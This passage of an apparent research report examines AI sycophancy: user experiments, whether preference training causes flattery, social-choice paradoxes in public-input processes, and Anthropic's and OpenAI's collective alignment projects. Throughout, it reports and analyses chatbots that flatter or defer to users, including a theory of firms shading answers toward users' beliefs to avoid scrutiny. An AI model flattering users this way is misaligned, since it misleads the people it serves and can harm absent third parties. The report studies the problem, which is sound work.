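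People may therefore find flattery more appealing in a quarrel than experiments on economic decisions suggest. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks in how much the chatbot moderated participants' choices. But their moral tasks were decisions such as how to divide a few dollars, in which participants had no past conduct to defend. None of the experiments discussed here gave the same people the same chatbots for both economic decisions and quarrels.

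The best explanation for the ratings is that people want validation only up to a point, which Conlon and Schwardmann call a "bliss point". The five-level study gives the most direct evidence because it compared the levels within one experiment. Trust and perceived competence rose as answers went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell as they became flattering. The other studies fit this pattern if ordinary chatbots are already near or past the bliss point. Ratings dropped when researchers made a chatbot less agreeable than usual, and stayed level or slipped slightly when they made it more agreeable.

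Ordinary chatbots do appear to be that agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026, and every one gave more arguments for what the user leaned toward than against it. They found no trend toward more flattery since 2024, which might be expected if developers had already reached the level of flattery users like.

But the exact point is uncertain, and it may be higher for people with something at stake. Participants in the five-level study, who trusted mild affirmation most, judged answers to other people's conflicts, while the people who chose a flattering chatbot over a neutral one were discussing their own lives. Averages can also hide large differences between people, as the nearly even split in the chatbot experiment suggests.

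These results suggest that if organizers of public input on AI behavior ask people to compare an ordinary answer with a blunt correction, people will probably choose the ordinary answer, and the process will endorse the flattery already in it. This is a more limited danger than the public wanting endless praise. The results do not show that people would choose an ordinary answer over one that was both warm and candid, because none of the experiments tested that choice with people discussing their own quarrels.

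Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered a trial in which 800 Americans rate AI answers either before or after learning which answer was correct. The trial could show whether people still like agreement once they know it was mistaken, but the researchers have not yet reported results. LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, describes an ongoing MIT project that tests how people respond to different levels of sycophancy in the substance and tone of an answer.

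### Whether ratings made the models flattering

The concern that human ratings teach models to flatter comes largely from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. They found that people and preference models, which predict human ratings, often favored well-written sycophantic answers, sometimes over true ones. Many later papers treat training on human preferences as the main cause of sycophancy.

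In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. A model usually learns from example answers before it learns from preferences. At the end of that earlier stage, the models' scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

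This is strong evidence against blaming preference training alone, at least for these models. Large commercial models may differ, because their developers use their own data and can collect ratings from millions of users. OpenAI partly blamed its use of such feedback for an unusually flattering ChatGPT update in 2025. Human taste can also influence a model through the example answers, if the people who write or select them favor agreeable ones. A developer that stopped rewarding flattery in its ratings but left it in its examples would probably still end up with a flattering model.

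A company could have a reason to build a flattering AI even if users got no pleasure from agreement. Cheng and Reshidi (2026) show this in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* with a mathematical model of a company that wants its AI to look as reliable on every topic as its advertising suggests. For example, a user might expect a treatment to help 20% of patients when the AI's best estimate is 40%. If the user is more likely to check a surprising answer, the company may do better with an AI that answers 35%, because the user is then less likely to check and discover how unreliable the AI is.

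In this theory, an answer is sycophantic when it is closer to the user's belief than the AI's estimate is. Flattery appears only if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones. If they check all answers equally often, the company's best policy is to have the AI give answers further from the user's belief than its estimate, because a bold answer suggests better information. Cheng and Reshidi have not tested the theory on real users. If it is right, a survey could find that nobody wants flattery even though users' checking habits continue to encourage it.

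## How reasonable individual wishes can add up to a flattering rule

A public-input process can produce a flattering default even if most participants want candor most of the time. It can also do so if each participant picks the worse answer only slightly more often than the better one, or if the people flattery harms have no vote. Each result follows from simple arithmetic but depends on assumptions that a real process may not meet.

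### Voting case by case or on a general rule

Suppose five people are choosing a chatbot's default response to users who describe a quarrel, a rejected job application or their first short story. The chatbot can offer comfort, which here means reassuring the user and leaving out criticism, or candor, which means including the criticism. Ana, Ben and Carla each want comfort in one situation and candor in the other two. Dan and Eve want comfort in all three.

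| | Quarrel | Job application | Short story | Wants in most situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Comfort | Candor | Candor | Candor |
| Ben | Candor | Comfort | Candor | Candor |
| Carla | Candor | Candor | Comfort | Candor |
| Dan | Comfort | Comfort | Comfort | Comfort |
| Eve | Comfort | Comfort | Comfort | Comfort |
| Result | Comfort, 3–2 | Comfort, 3–2 | Comfort, 3–2 | Candor, 3–2 |

If organizers ask about each situation separately, as OpenAI did when it had people rank answers prompt by prompt, comfort wins every vote. Candor wins if they instead ask for one rule to cover all three situations and people vote for the rule that fits more of their wishes. The results differ even though nobody has changed their mind, because Dan and Eve gain a different ally in each separate vote.

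Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual opinions into a group decision, call this the Ostrogorski paradox. They usually present it as a problem for elections. Kelly uses the same five-voter pattern to show how a candidate can win while holding the minority position on every issue. According to Grandi's *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), Rae and Daudt named the paradox in 1976 and saw it as a dilemma between two equally desirable procedures.

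That description fits the chatbot example too, because there is a case for comfort everywhere. It satisfies 9 of the 15 wishes in the table, while candor everywhere satisfies 6 and gives Dan and Eve nothing they want. Voting case by case satisfies as many separate wishes as possible, whereas the general vote picks the rule that more people mostly agree with. The paradox does not inherently favor flattery, because if everyone in the table wanted the opposite, case-by-case voting would produce candor everywhere and the general vote would produce comfort.

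Further votes would not settle the matter. Suppose the group starts with candor everywhere, and Ana, Dan and Eve vote 3 to 2 for an exception for quarrels. Ben, Dan and Eve then pass an exception for job applications, and Carla, Dan and Eve pass one for short stories. The group now has comfort everywhere, which loses 3 to 2 to candor everywhere, so the votes can start again. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, prove that when voters agree on how much each issue matters, only a package that matches the majority on every issue can be unbeatable by any other package. Here that package is comfort everywhere, which can be beaten, so the outcome depends on which vote comes last.

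The example assumes that each person weighs the three situations equally. If Ana cares more about quarrels than about the other two situations combined, she will vote for comfort as the general rule, and both methods will favor comfort.

The paradox also requires fairly close votes. If the winning side averages at least 75% across the issues, a majority cannot disagree with most of the results. This is because if more than half the voters agreed with fewer than half the results, average agreement would be below 75% even if everyone else agreed with every result. In the example, the average is 60%. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a result that a reversal is also impossible if every pair of voters differs on less than about 41% of the issues.

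*On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* puts the chance of a strict reversal, in which the general vote goes against the majority on every issue, below 2% for three issues and a large electorate, and nearly zero for four issues. A strict reversal is therefore unlikely in a process that covers many prompts, although milder conflicts between the two methods are more likely.

If the public asks for candor in general but picks comforting answers in particular cases, the paradox is a possible explanation but probably not the main one. People may have different things in mind when they answer general and specific questions. PRISM respondents who asked for truth, for example, mostly meant correct facts. To tell these explanations apart, organizers would need the same people's answers to both kinds of question.

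### When a group's reasons contradict its conclusion

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) analyzes a related problem called the discursive dilemma, which arises when a group votes on both a conclusion and the reasons for it. In the paper's court example, most judges find that a valid contract existed, and most find that the defendant's conduct breached it. But only one judge accepts both points, so most judges find the defendant not liable.

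The same thing could happen with the birthday quarrel. Suppose three people agree that the chatbot should tell the user "you did nothing wrong" if and only if cancelling was reasonable and calling the friend dramatic was fair.

| | Was cancelling reasonable? | Was the reply to the friend fair? | Say "you did nothing wrong"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | No | No |
| Second person | No | Yes | No |
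| Third person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If organizers collect votes on the two reasons and derive the answer from them, the chatbot will reassure the user, even though two of the three people think it shouldn't. Asking only whether it should reassure the user would produce the opposite result.

Grandi shows that the Ostrogorski paradox has the same form as the discursive dilemma. Each person accepts a general rule if, and only if, they accept it in most situations, but the majority results break this link between reasons and conclusion. Pigozzi (2005), in *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making*, points out that the discursive dilemma leaves the group with a logical contradiction, while the Ostrogorski result merely changes with the level at which people vote. A developer could run a chatbot on a default that most people disagree with in most situations,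 but the developer could not coherently publish a rule together with reasons that contradict it.

A better voting method would not fully solve the problem. List and Pettit consider methods that accept any combination of consistent individual views and treat all people and all propositions alike, so that equal support always brings the same result. They prove that no such method can guarantee the group a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes everything those judgments imply. A group has to give up at least one of these requirements, for example by letting votes on the reasons override votes on the conclusion, and that choice may also determine whether the chatbot flatters.

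The conflict disappears if people differ only in how much comfort they want, not in which situations they want it. Suppose organizers could line participants up from gentlest to bluntest, so that whenever one person wants comfort in a situation, everyone gentler wants it too. With an odd number of people, the majority view on every question would then match the view of the person in the middle. Since that person's views are consistent, the majority's would be too. This follows from a theorem by List, which List and Pettit discuss. No such lineup exists for Ana, Ben and Carla, because each wants comfort in a situation where the other two want candor.

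The Ostrogorski paradox and the discursive dilemma can both arise on questions with no right answer, such as matters of taste, as long as each person's views are consistent and everyone agrees on how the parts determine the whole.

### The jury theorem in reverse

Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, is a classic argument for trusting majorities. Suppose one of two answers is better, and each of *n* people independently picks it with probability *p*. If *n* is odd, the probability that the majority picks the better answer is

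P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. When *p* is above one half, this probability rises toward 1 as the group grows. When *p* is below one half, it falls toward 0.

| Number of voters | Majority right if *p* = 0.45 | Majority right if *p* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
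| 11 | 37% | 63% |
| 101 | 16% | 84% |
| 1,001 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

A larger sample measures people's preferences more accurately. But if people lean even slightly toward the worse answer, it also makes the wrong result more certain. A shared liking for agreement, like the one in the *Science* experiments, could make them lean that way.

Training on human feedback can then magnify the bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes a standard model in which training multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a chatbot initially flatters half the time and, as in the earlier example, six raters in ten prefer flattery. The odds of flattery then become 1.5^β to 1, so the chatbot flatters 60% of the time at β = 1 and 88% at β = 5. Recruiting more raters would make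 the estimate of their preference for flattery more precise but would not reduce that preference.

### Voters who share the same influences

Condorcet's theorem assumes that votes are statistically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that even a secret ballot doesn't make them so, because voters share evidence, concepts and circumstances. For example, people who judge a chatbot's answer about a quarrel all read the same one-sided account.

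In one common model, each voter copies a shared source with probability π and otherwise judges alone. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the source is exactly as reliable as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². Suppose everyone, including the source, has a 0.45 chance of being right, and voters copy the source about a third of the time (π = 0.32, for a correlation of about 0.1). In a large crowd, about 63% vote for the better answer when the source is right, and about 31% do when it is wrong. The majority therefore almost always repeats the source's answer and is right 45% of the time, the same as a single voter.

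*Odds Law* (2026) gives a more general formula. When the votes of *n* people have correlation γ, their vote shares are only as stable as those of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, the vote shares of a thousand people are only as stable as those of about ten independent voters.

Dependence therefore weakens the theorem, since a biased crowd becomes less certain to be wrong and a competent one less certain to be right. It also makes a shared bias harder to detect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that working conditions can bias all raters in the same way, in which case checking whether they agree will not remove the bias.

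Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) defend a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". It allows for misleading circumstances as long as helpful ones are at least as common. That condition may well hold for AI answers as a whole. But people could judge most answers well and still tend to be wrong about the flattering ones, and a larger crowd would do worse on those.

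### Questions with no right answer

The jury theorem applies only if one answer is better regardless of how anyone votes. If 55% of participants prefer a chatbot that uses exclamation marks, they have expressed a taste, so the majority can't be right or wrong. Whether the user gave the friend an hour's notice is a matter of fact, so the theorem can apply to a vote on it.

The question of whether it was fair to call the friend dramatic lies somewhere in between, because philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that jury theorems do not require moral truths independent of human opinion. A standard a society had settled on before the vote would be enough.

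When organizers ask which of two answers is "better", participants could take that to mean more accurate, more pleasant or more useful to the person who asked. If they are judging pleasantness, a majority can choose flattery without being mistaken, but that isn't evidence that flattery helps anyone.

People can also be wrong about what is good for them. The encyclopedia describes versions of the jury theorem in which each voter tries to pick the option that best serves their own interests, so the right vote can differ from person to person. A user who enjoys hearing that the friend overreacted, and then loses the friendship, may have voted against their own interests. If most people make that mistake, majority voting will tend to give most of them the worse option for them.

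### People without a vote

Even voters who know exactly what is good for them can choose a rule that does more harm than good. Suppose validating a user who has quarreled with someone is worth +1 to the user and −2 to the other person. If only users vote, and each thinks only of their own quarrel, they will all vote for validation.

Now suppose people vote before learning which side of the quarrel they will be on, with an equal chance of either. The expected value of validation is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so they will all reject it. This result assumes that one person's gain can be compared with another's loss and that voters care only about the average outcome, but it doesn't assume that the quarrel has a right answer.

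The value of validation to a person also depends on how likely they think they are to be the user. If they put that probability at *q*, validation is worth *q* − 2(1 − *q*) to them, which is positive only if *q* is above two-thirds. People who often take their quarrels to a chatbot, and whose friends rarely do, would still have a selfish reason to vote for validation.

But users who ask about a quarrel as often as the other person does lose out under their own rule, because they gain 1 when they ask and lose 2 when the other person asks. The people harmed may therefore be in the sample but thinking only as users, particularly if organizers ask which answer they would like to receive.

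Giving everyone affected a vote would not always solve the problem, because a majority vote ignores how much each person gains or loses. If three siblings each ask a chatbot about their quarrel with a fourth, the vote would be 3 to 1 for validating the three, even if that gave them a total benefit of 3 units and harmed the fourth by 6.

Training on users' ratings can have the same blind spot. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) measures how one person's data affects another as the second person's welfare under a model trained on everyone's data, minus their welfare under a model trained without the first person's data. A friend who never rates an answer can be worse off by this measure while having no influence on the model.

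The values +1 and −2 are illustrative. Flattered participants in the *Science* experiments were less willing to apologize, which suggests a loss to the other person, but the researchers did not measure that loss. Adding up gains and losses also treats every loss alike. A controlling partner may lose something when a chatbot supports a user who wants to leave, but few people would consider that loss a reason to withhold the support. To exclude such a loss, organizers would need to judge who was in the right.

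## Public-input projects at Anthropic and OpenAI

Members of the public who took part in Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects asked for chatbots that are both honest and kind. Neither company made people choose between the two in a case like the birthday quarrel, so the results don't show which one they would give up. OpenAI has turned down or postponed some popular requests, but the decisions it has explained concerned politics and erotica, not comfort.

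### How Anthropic turned votes into principles

For Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, which matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region but could not track race. The team screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends and family, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

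Participants could answer each statement with "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure", and had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement of their own. The team supplied 21 examples of suitable rules, seven of which drew directly on Anthropic's existing constitution. It then removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant contributions, which left 275 statements.

A simple majority was not enough for a statement to become a principle. Software sorted participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike. For each statement *s*, the team estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares:

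Consensus(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

The cutoff was 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each to pass, while one with 95% agreement in the first group needed about 76% in the second. A hypothetical proposal that the chatbot always take the user's side would have failed with a score of 0.57 if 95% of one group and 60% of the other had supported it. With 51% support in each group, it would have scored only 0.26.

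This method therefore protects against a flattering rule that only a narrow majority or one group wants, but not against one that both groups want. It also favors statements so general that hardly anyone objects to them. The median statement scored 0.70, so even this demanding cutoff excluded only somewhat more than half of the statements.

Huang and colleagues set the cutoff by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. They wanted the two constitutions to be comparable, and thought training was more likely to work if the public's was similar in length. They did not base the cutoff on how much agreement a rule should need, so less popular rules would have qualified if Anthropic's constitution had been longer.

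Editing also changed what some rules required. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass", which the team expanded to "The AI should never sexually harass users." Under the final principle, the model should choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". The edits turned a flat ban into a comparison between responses based on users' perceptions. A rule against flattery with similar wording would be weak, because many flattered participants in the *Science* experiments described the AI as objective or honest.

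### Truth and kindness in the two constitutions

Anthropic published the public's 75 principles alongside its own 58 and estimated that the two sets share about half of their ideas. The table compares the passages most relevant to flattery.

| Subject | The public's principles | Anthropic's principles in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | "as truthful as possible"; "most grounded in facts" | "least dishonest, abusive, harmful, misleading" |
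| Emotional support | "most likely to promote good mental health" | No direct counterpart |
| Kindness | "most friendly"; "most kind, honest, objective, and helpful" | "more friendly, amiable, conscientious, and socially acceptable" |
| Judging people | "least likely to judge and condemn users" | Not "excessively condescending, reactive, obnoxious, or condemnatory" |
| Attachment | "least nasty and least leads a person on" | "least intended to build a relationship with the user" |

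The public emphasized objectivity and impartiality more than Anthropic did, and described good behavior to encourage more often than bad behavior to avoid. But neither constitution mentions flattery or has a principle telling the model to volunteer unwelcome truths about a user's conduct. The public's principles about truth mostly concern facts and the AI's own limits, much like the PRISM answers.

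The clearest difference concerns attachment. Anthropic's principles discouraged the AI from building relationships with users and favored responses that do not imply it has feelings. The public wanted the model to identify itself as an AI and not lead people on, but did not ask it to avoid building a relationship. A model trained on the public's principles would therefore have less reason to avoid acting as a companion. However, Anthropic's restrictions would not stop a model from flattering someone in a single answer, since telling them "You did nothing wrong" neither builds a relationship nor implies feelings.

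Several of the public's principles could support either a flattering or a candid reply to the birthday quarrel. Promoting good mental health might mean soothing the user tonight, or helping them keep the friend. One principle describes the preferred response as "most open and honest, and most likely to go along with the flow". An open and honest reply would mention the insult, while one that went along with the user might not. Another favors responses that encourage users to look to other sources, which could lead the chatbot to suggest hearing the friend's side.

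### How the trained models differed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The first model showed less bias across nine social dimensions in a test of stereotypes, and did about as well as the second on language, math, helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked about contentious topics, the first model tended to reframe them positively where the second might refuse.

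Positive reframing could produce either candor or flattery. In the birthday quarrel, the chatbot might tell the user that they clearly value the friendship and suggest an apology, or it might dwell on the user's good intentions without mentioning the insult. The main evaluations did not measure flattery, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its constitution. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can train a capable model on rules from the public, but it does not show whether those rules made the model more or less flattering.

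Anthropic later used a small part of the result. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this project on respect for disability rights. The public's constitution included a preference for responses that are understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, an idea Anthropic identified as missing from its own.

### OpenAI's comparison with its own rules

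OpenAI started from a document it had already written and checked whether people agreed with it. By February 2025, it was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. The collective alignment study followed that August. Roughly a third of its participants lived in the United States, and all had to read English. They ranked four answers to each prompt. Three reflected different views of how to respond, and the fourth came from OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

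Participants did not read the Model Spec. To compare their preferences with it, OpenAI built a "Model Spec Ranker", an AI model that used the Spec's rules to rank the same four answers. If the prompt had been the birthday quarrel, a participant might have ranked a warm, candid answer first and a flattering one second. The Ranker would have ranked the answers using the rules on honesty and empathy, and OpenAI would have measured how well the two rankings matched.

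On average, people agreed with the Ranker about 80% of the time when it ran on GPT-5 Thinking. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The largest gaps were on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The agreement on honesty is weaker evidence about flattery than it sounds. The two rules OpenAI cites under honesty tell the model to express uncertainty and to avoid overstepping (doing more than the user asked). Someone could agree with both and still want the chatbot to take their side in a quarrel. The prompts in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) covered 12 principles from the February 2025 Model Spec, including "Be empathetic" but not the rule against sycophancy.

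The Ranker could also have been biased toward the same answers as participants. OpenAI acknowledges that its underlying model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. If both the Ranker and the participants favored agreeable answers, their agreement would be high, but it would not show that either had followed the Model Spec's position on flattery.

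### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In the first, an AI model looked for patterns in them, proposed changes to the Model Spec, and used the Ranker to test whether each change brought the rules closer to people's rankings. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written explanations supported those changes.

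The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated version missed. A process that looks only for statistical patterns could also miss the difference between a user who needs comfort and one who needs correction.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against its safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that do not show up in individual answers. The company was less willing to change rules higher in its hierarchy. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), which summarizes the announcement, gives the wording of one adopted change and the reasons for two refusals.

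| Proposal | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Allow political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | Clarified an existing rule, which still bans exploiting the traits of a person or group to manipulate them |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Could enable political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
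| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Fitted OpenAI's existing intentions, but needed more research and product work |

OpenAI rejected tailored political content, which many participants wanted, because of its possible effect on society. On erotica, the company agreed with participants about the goal and objected only to the timing. By mid-October 2025, it had said it would allow erotic content for adults, which drew criticism (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

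The reasoning about political content could extend to flattery. A single tailored political message may look harmless to the person ranking it, and the danger appears only when a model produces millions of them. Likewise, one reassuring answer about a quarrel may do little damage, but a model that reassures everyone by default could leave many more people unwilling to apologize. OpenAI has not published a case of refusing a public preference for comfort on these grounds. Its decisions do show that participants in the study could influence the rules but not set them.

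### Judging answers in isolation

OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged behaviors "in isolation, without weighing tradeoffs between principles", which is the most important limitation it admits regarding flattery. It gives the example of erotica, which participants assessed without considering children's safety or emotional reliance.

Emotional reliance matters just as much when judging comforting replies. A participant who sees one gentle reply to a lonely user can reasonably rank it first. But participants who ranked single answers could not see what would happen if the user returned every evening for a month, heard the same reassurance and stopped calling friends. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that such effects can build up over repeated conversations.

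After ranking the answers by personal preference, participants in the study ranked them again by what would be best for the world, which could have widened their view. The two rankings sometimes differed sharply. On the question of whether people should stop eating beef, one participant's favorite answer defended beef as part of many cultures' heritage, but the same participant ranked that answer last for the world and a balanced one first. A similar pair of questions about the birthday quarrel could distinguish the reply people would enjoy from the one they think a chatbot should give everyone, though it would still leave out the effects of repeated use.

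Participants often judged conversations they were unlikely to have themselves. In 41% of the 18,384 assessments OpenAI released, the participant was "not at all likely" to ask a chatbot such a question, and only 10% came from participants who were extremely likely to. People who rely on a chatbot for comfort therefore had little chance to explain what they would lose.

In 47% of the assessments, participants thought the correct answer depended on a person's values or culture, while in 29% they thought there was a single correct answer. The jury theorem applies only to questions with a right answer, so it probably doesn't cover much of what OpenAI asked about.

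### The criteria behind the rankings

CoVal, which OpenAI released in January 2026, records some of the reasons behind the rankings in the collective alignment study. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria, and any they added themselves, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). After cleaning, the full dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues add up the contributions of all the criteria it satisfies. If *n* people rated a criterion and their average rating was *m*, its contribution is

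*m* × *n*^(1/4).

They then divide the total by the highest score that any answer to the prompt could achieve. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but doubling the weight takes 16 times as many raters. If 16 people give "acknowledge the user's feelings" an average rating of 6, it contributes 6 × 2 = 12 points. Participants can also write their own criteria, which nobody else sees or rates, so one person who writes "never criticize the user" and rates it 10 adds a criterion worth 10 points. One person's strong wish for flattery could therefore count almost as much as the moderate view of 16 people.

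A second version, CoVal-core, is less vulnerable to this problem. For each prompt, an AI model and human reviewers merged similar criteria and kept up to four that had high ratings and seemed compatible. An answer's score is the share of these criteria it meets. But merging and filtering the criteria removes much of the disagreement, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the result often reflects the dominant views among participants.

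They warn that "a higher score is not always better". The criteria reflect the biases of the people who wrote them and can conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom. A developer that trained a model to maximize the score could also get long answers that address every criterion superficially. If participants liked flattery, a flattering answer would score well, and the score would accurately measure how well the answer matched their taste.

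In a test of whether the scores predict preferences, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. The higher-scoring answer won slightly more than 60% of individual comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. The scores matched the participants' combined ranking in about three-quarters of comparisons. The criteria therefore capture only part of what people like.

### When reassurance conflicts with correction

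Hitzig and colleagues list "be warm vs. be direct" among the conflicts they found in the criteria. None of the examples they published concerns a personal quarrel, but one comes fairly close. A manager who thinks women are "too emotional" for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants favored warning the manager about the legal risks. On balance they also favored two criteria that pull in different directions:

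- "State a clear moral objection to discriminating against women in hiring."
- "Maintain a neutral, non-judgmental tone instead of scolding or applauding the user."

The published example shows only whether each average rating was positive or negative, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 16 people rated each criterion, and the averages were 8 for the legal warning, 4 for the moral objection and 5 for the non-judgmental tone. The criteria are then worth 16, 8 and 10 points.

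| Answer | Criteria met | Points | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the manager and scolds them | Warning, objection | 24 | 71% |
| Warns the manager gently but does not object | Warning, tone | 26 | 76% |
| Warns the manager and calmly explains why discrimination is wrong | Warning, objection, tone | 34 | 100% |

If the process offered only the first two answers, the one without the moral objection would win by 2 points. If the objection's average rating rose from 4 to 6, the scolding answer would win instead, by 28 points to 26. The third answer beats both, but participants can choose it only if someone has written it. Organizers who offer only a harsh correction and a soft evasion may mistake people's objection to the harshness for an objection to being corrected.

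CoVal-core left out both conflicting criteria. It kept the legal warning and added that the answer should challenge sexist stereotypes, point out the advantages of women in leadership, and not encourage men-only job advertising. An answer that met these criteria would be candid in telling the manager that their belief is mistaken, but it might not say that acting on it would be wrong.

Another published prompt, about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, had a similar result. Some participants wanted the model to discuss only the advantages, as the user had asked, while others wanted it to mention drawbacks for women. The core criteria require a neutral tone, without praise or condemnation, and a mention of the effect on gender equality. In both cases, the selected criteria favor giving unwelcome or unrequested information without condemning anyone, which is close to what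 this report calls warm candor. The evidence is modest because OpenAI chose a handful of examples to illustrate its method, and because participants lose nothing when the model corrects a sexist manager.

A third example shows that a model can score well while deferring to the user. A parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", without saying what those beliefs are. Under the core criteria, the model should avoid personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. An answer can hardly do both, yet OpenAI credited GPT-5 Thinking with meeting all four of the prompt's criteria. The answer had one script that affirmed same-sex relationships and another for families whose faith teaches that sex belongs in marriage between a man and a woman. Offering both may well be the most useful reply, but it lets parents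 pick the script that fits what they already believe, so the perfect score doesn't show that the model took the position participants asked for.

The same prompt shows that empathy can extend to people other than the user. Participants wanted the model to encourage the parent to express unconditional love for the child, who was not part of the conversation. In the birthday quarrel, a comparable criterion would be whether the model considers how the friend felt about an hour's notice.

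### How much depends on the question and the day

How organizers ask for people's judgment may affect how much people reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta used an AI model to grade how much the answers in three datasets of human judgments agreed with the user. They then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed with the user more, and subtracted the share in which people preferred the one that agreed less.

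| Collection | Who judged the answers | Lean toward agreement overall | Lean when the user made an invalid moral or personal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers picking the more helpful answer as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website comparing chatbots | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries comparing four answers, in a project on diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

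The preference for agreement was weak overall, and the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The last column is more relevant to flattery because it covers cases where the user needed correcting. In those cases, visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favored the more agreeable answer, while participants in Community Alignment slightly favored the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the first group may have just picked the answers they liked, while the second may have judged the answers with values in mind.

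In OpenAI's study, as in Community Alignment, people compared four answers to value-sensitive prompts, so the study may have encouraged less flattery than everyday ratings do. But the three collections also differ in their participants, prompts and answers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also did not analyze OpenAI's data.

Opinions can also change when the question stays the same. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. In January 2024, the company reported that many teams had found that public opinion changed frequently, even from day to day. If about half the public supported a comforting default, the result could depend on the day of the vote.

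*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of these answers are not settled preferences. People often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the wording. In two collections of human feedback, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The analysis concerned harm, so the figures for flattery could be higher or lower. Inconsistency is also not always a defect, because raters may change their minds after noticing something they had missed.

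Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, tried to bring out such considerations. Some of their participants compared four sample answers to a controversial or risky request, much as in OpenAI's study, and wrote instructions for how an AI should respond. They then explored a map of the choices that lead to different answers, such as how to frame the question and which values to put first, and wrote instructions again. Participants said the map helped them see decisions that an ordinary answer hides. Only 15 people took part, across three subject areas, so the study cannot show which way opinion on flattery would move. For the birthday quarrel, such a map might include whether the chatbot should assume that the user wants comfort and how much weight to give the absent friend.

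In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* confirmed that the company was still investing in collective alignment. Asking some participants the same questions again on a later day would be an easy improvement, because it would show whether people who preferred comfort still do.

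## Deliberative polls on chatbots and what discussion changed

After a weekend of discussion, participants in Germany and Spain became more favorable to chatbots that respond to users' emotions. In Brazil and the United States, discussion had no clear effect on participants' views of such chatbots. No deliberative poll on AI appears to have asked whether a chatbot should comfort users or correct them, so these polls can't show whether informed people would choose candor.

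### What Fishkin's method is meant to reveal

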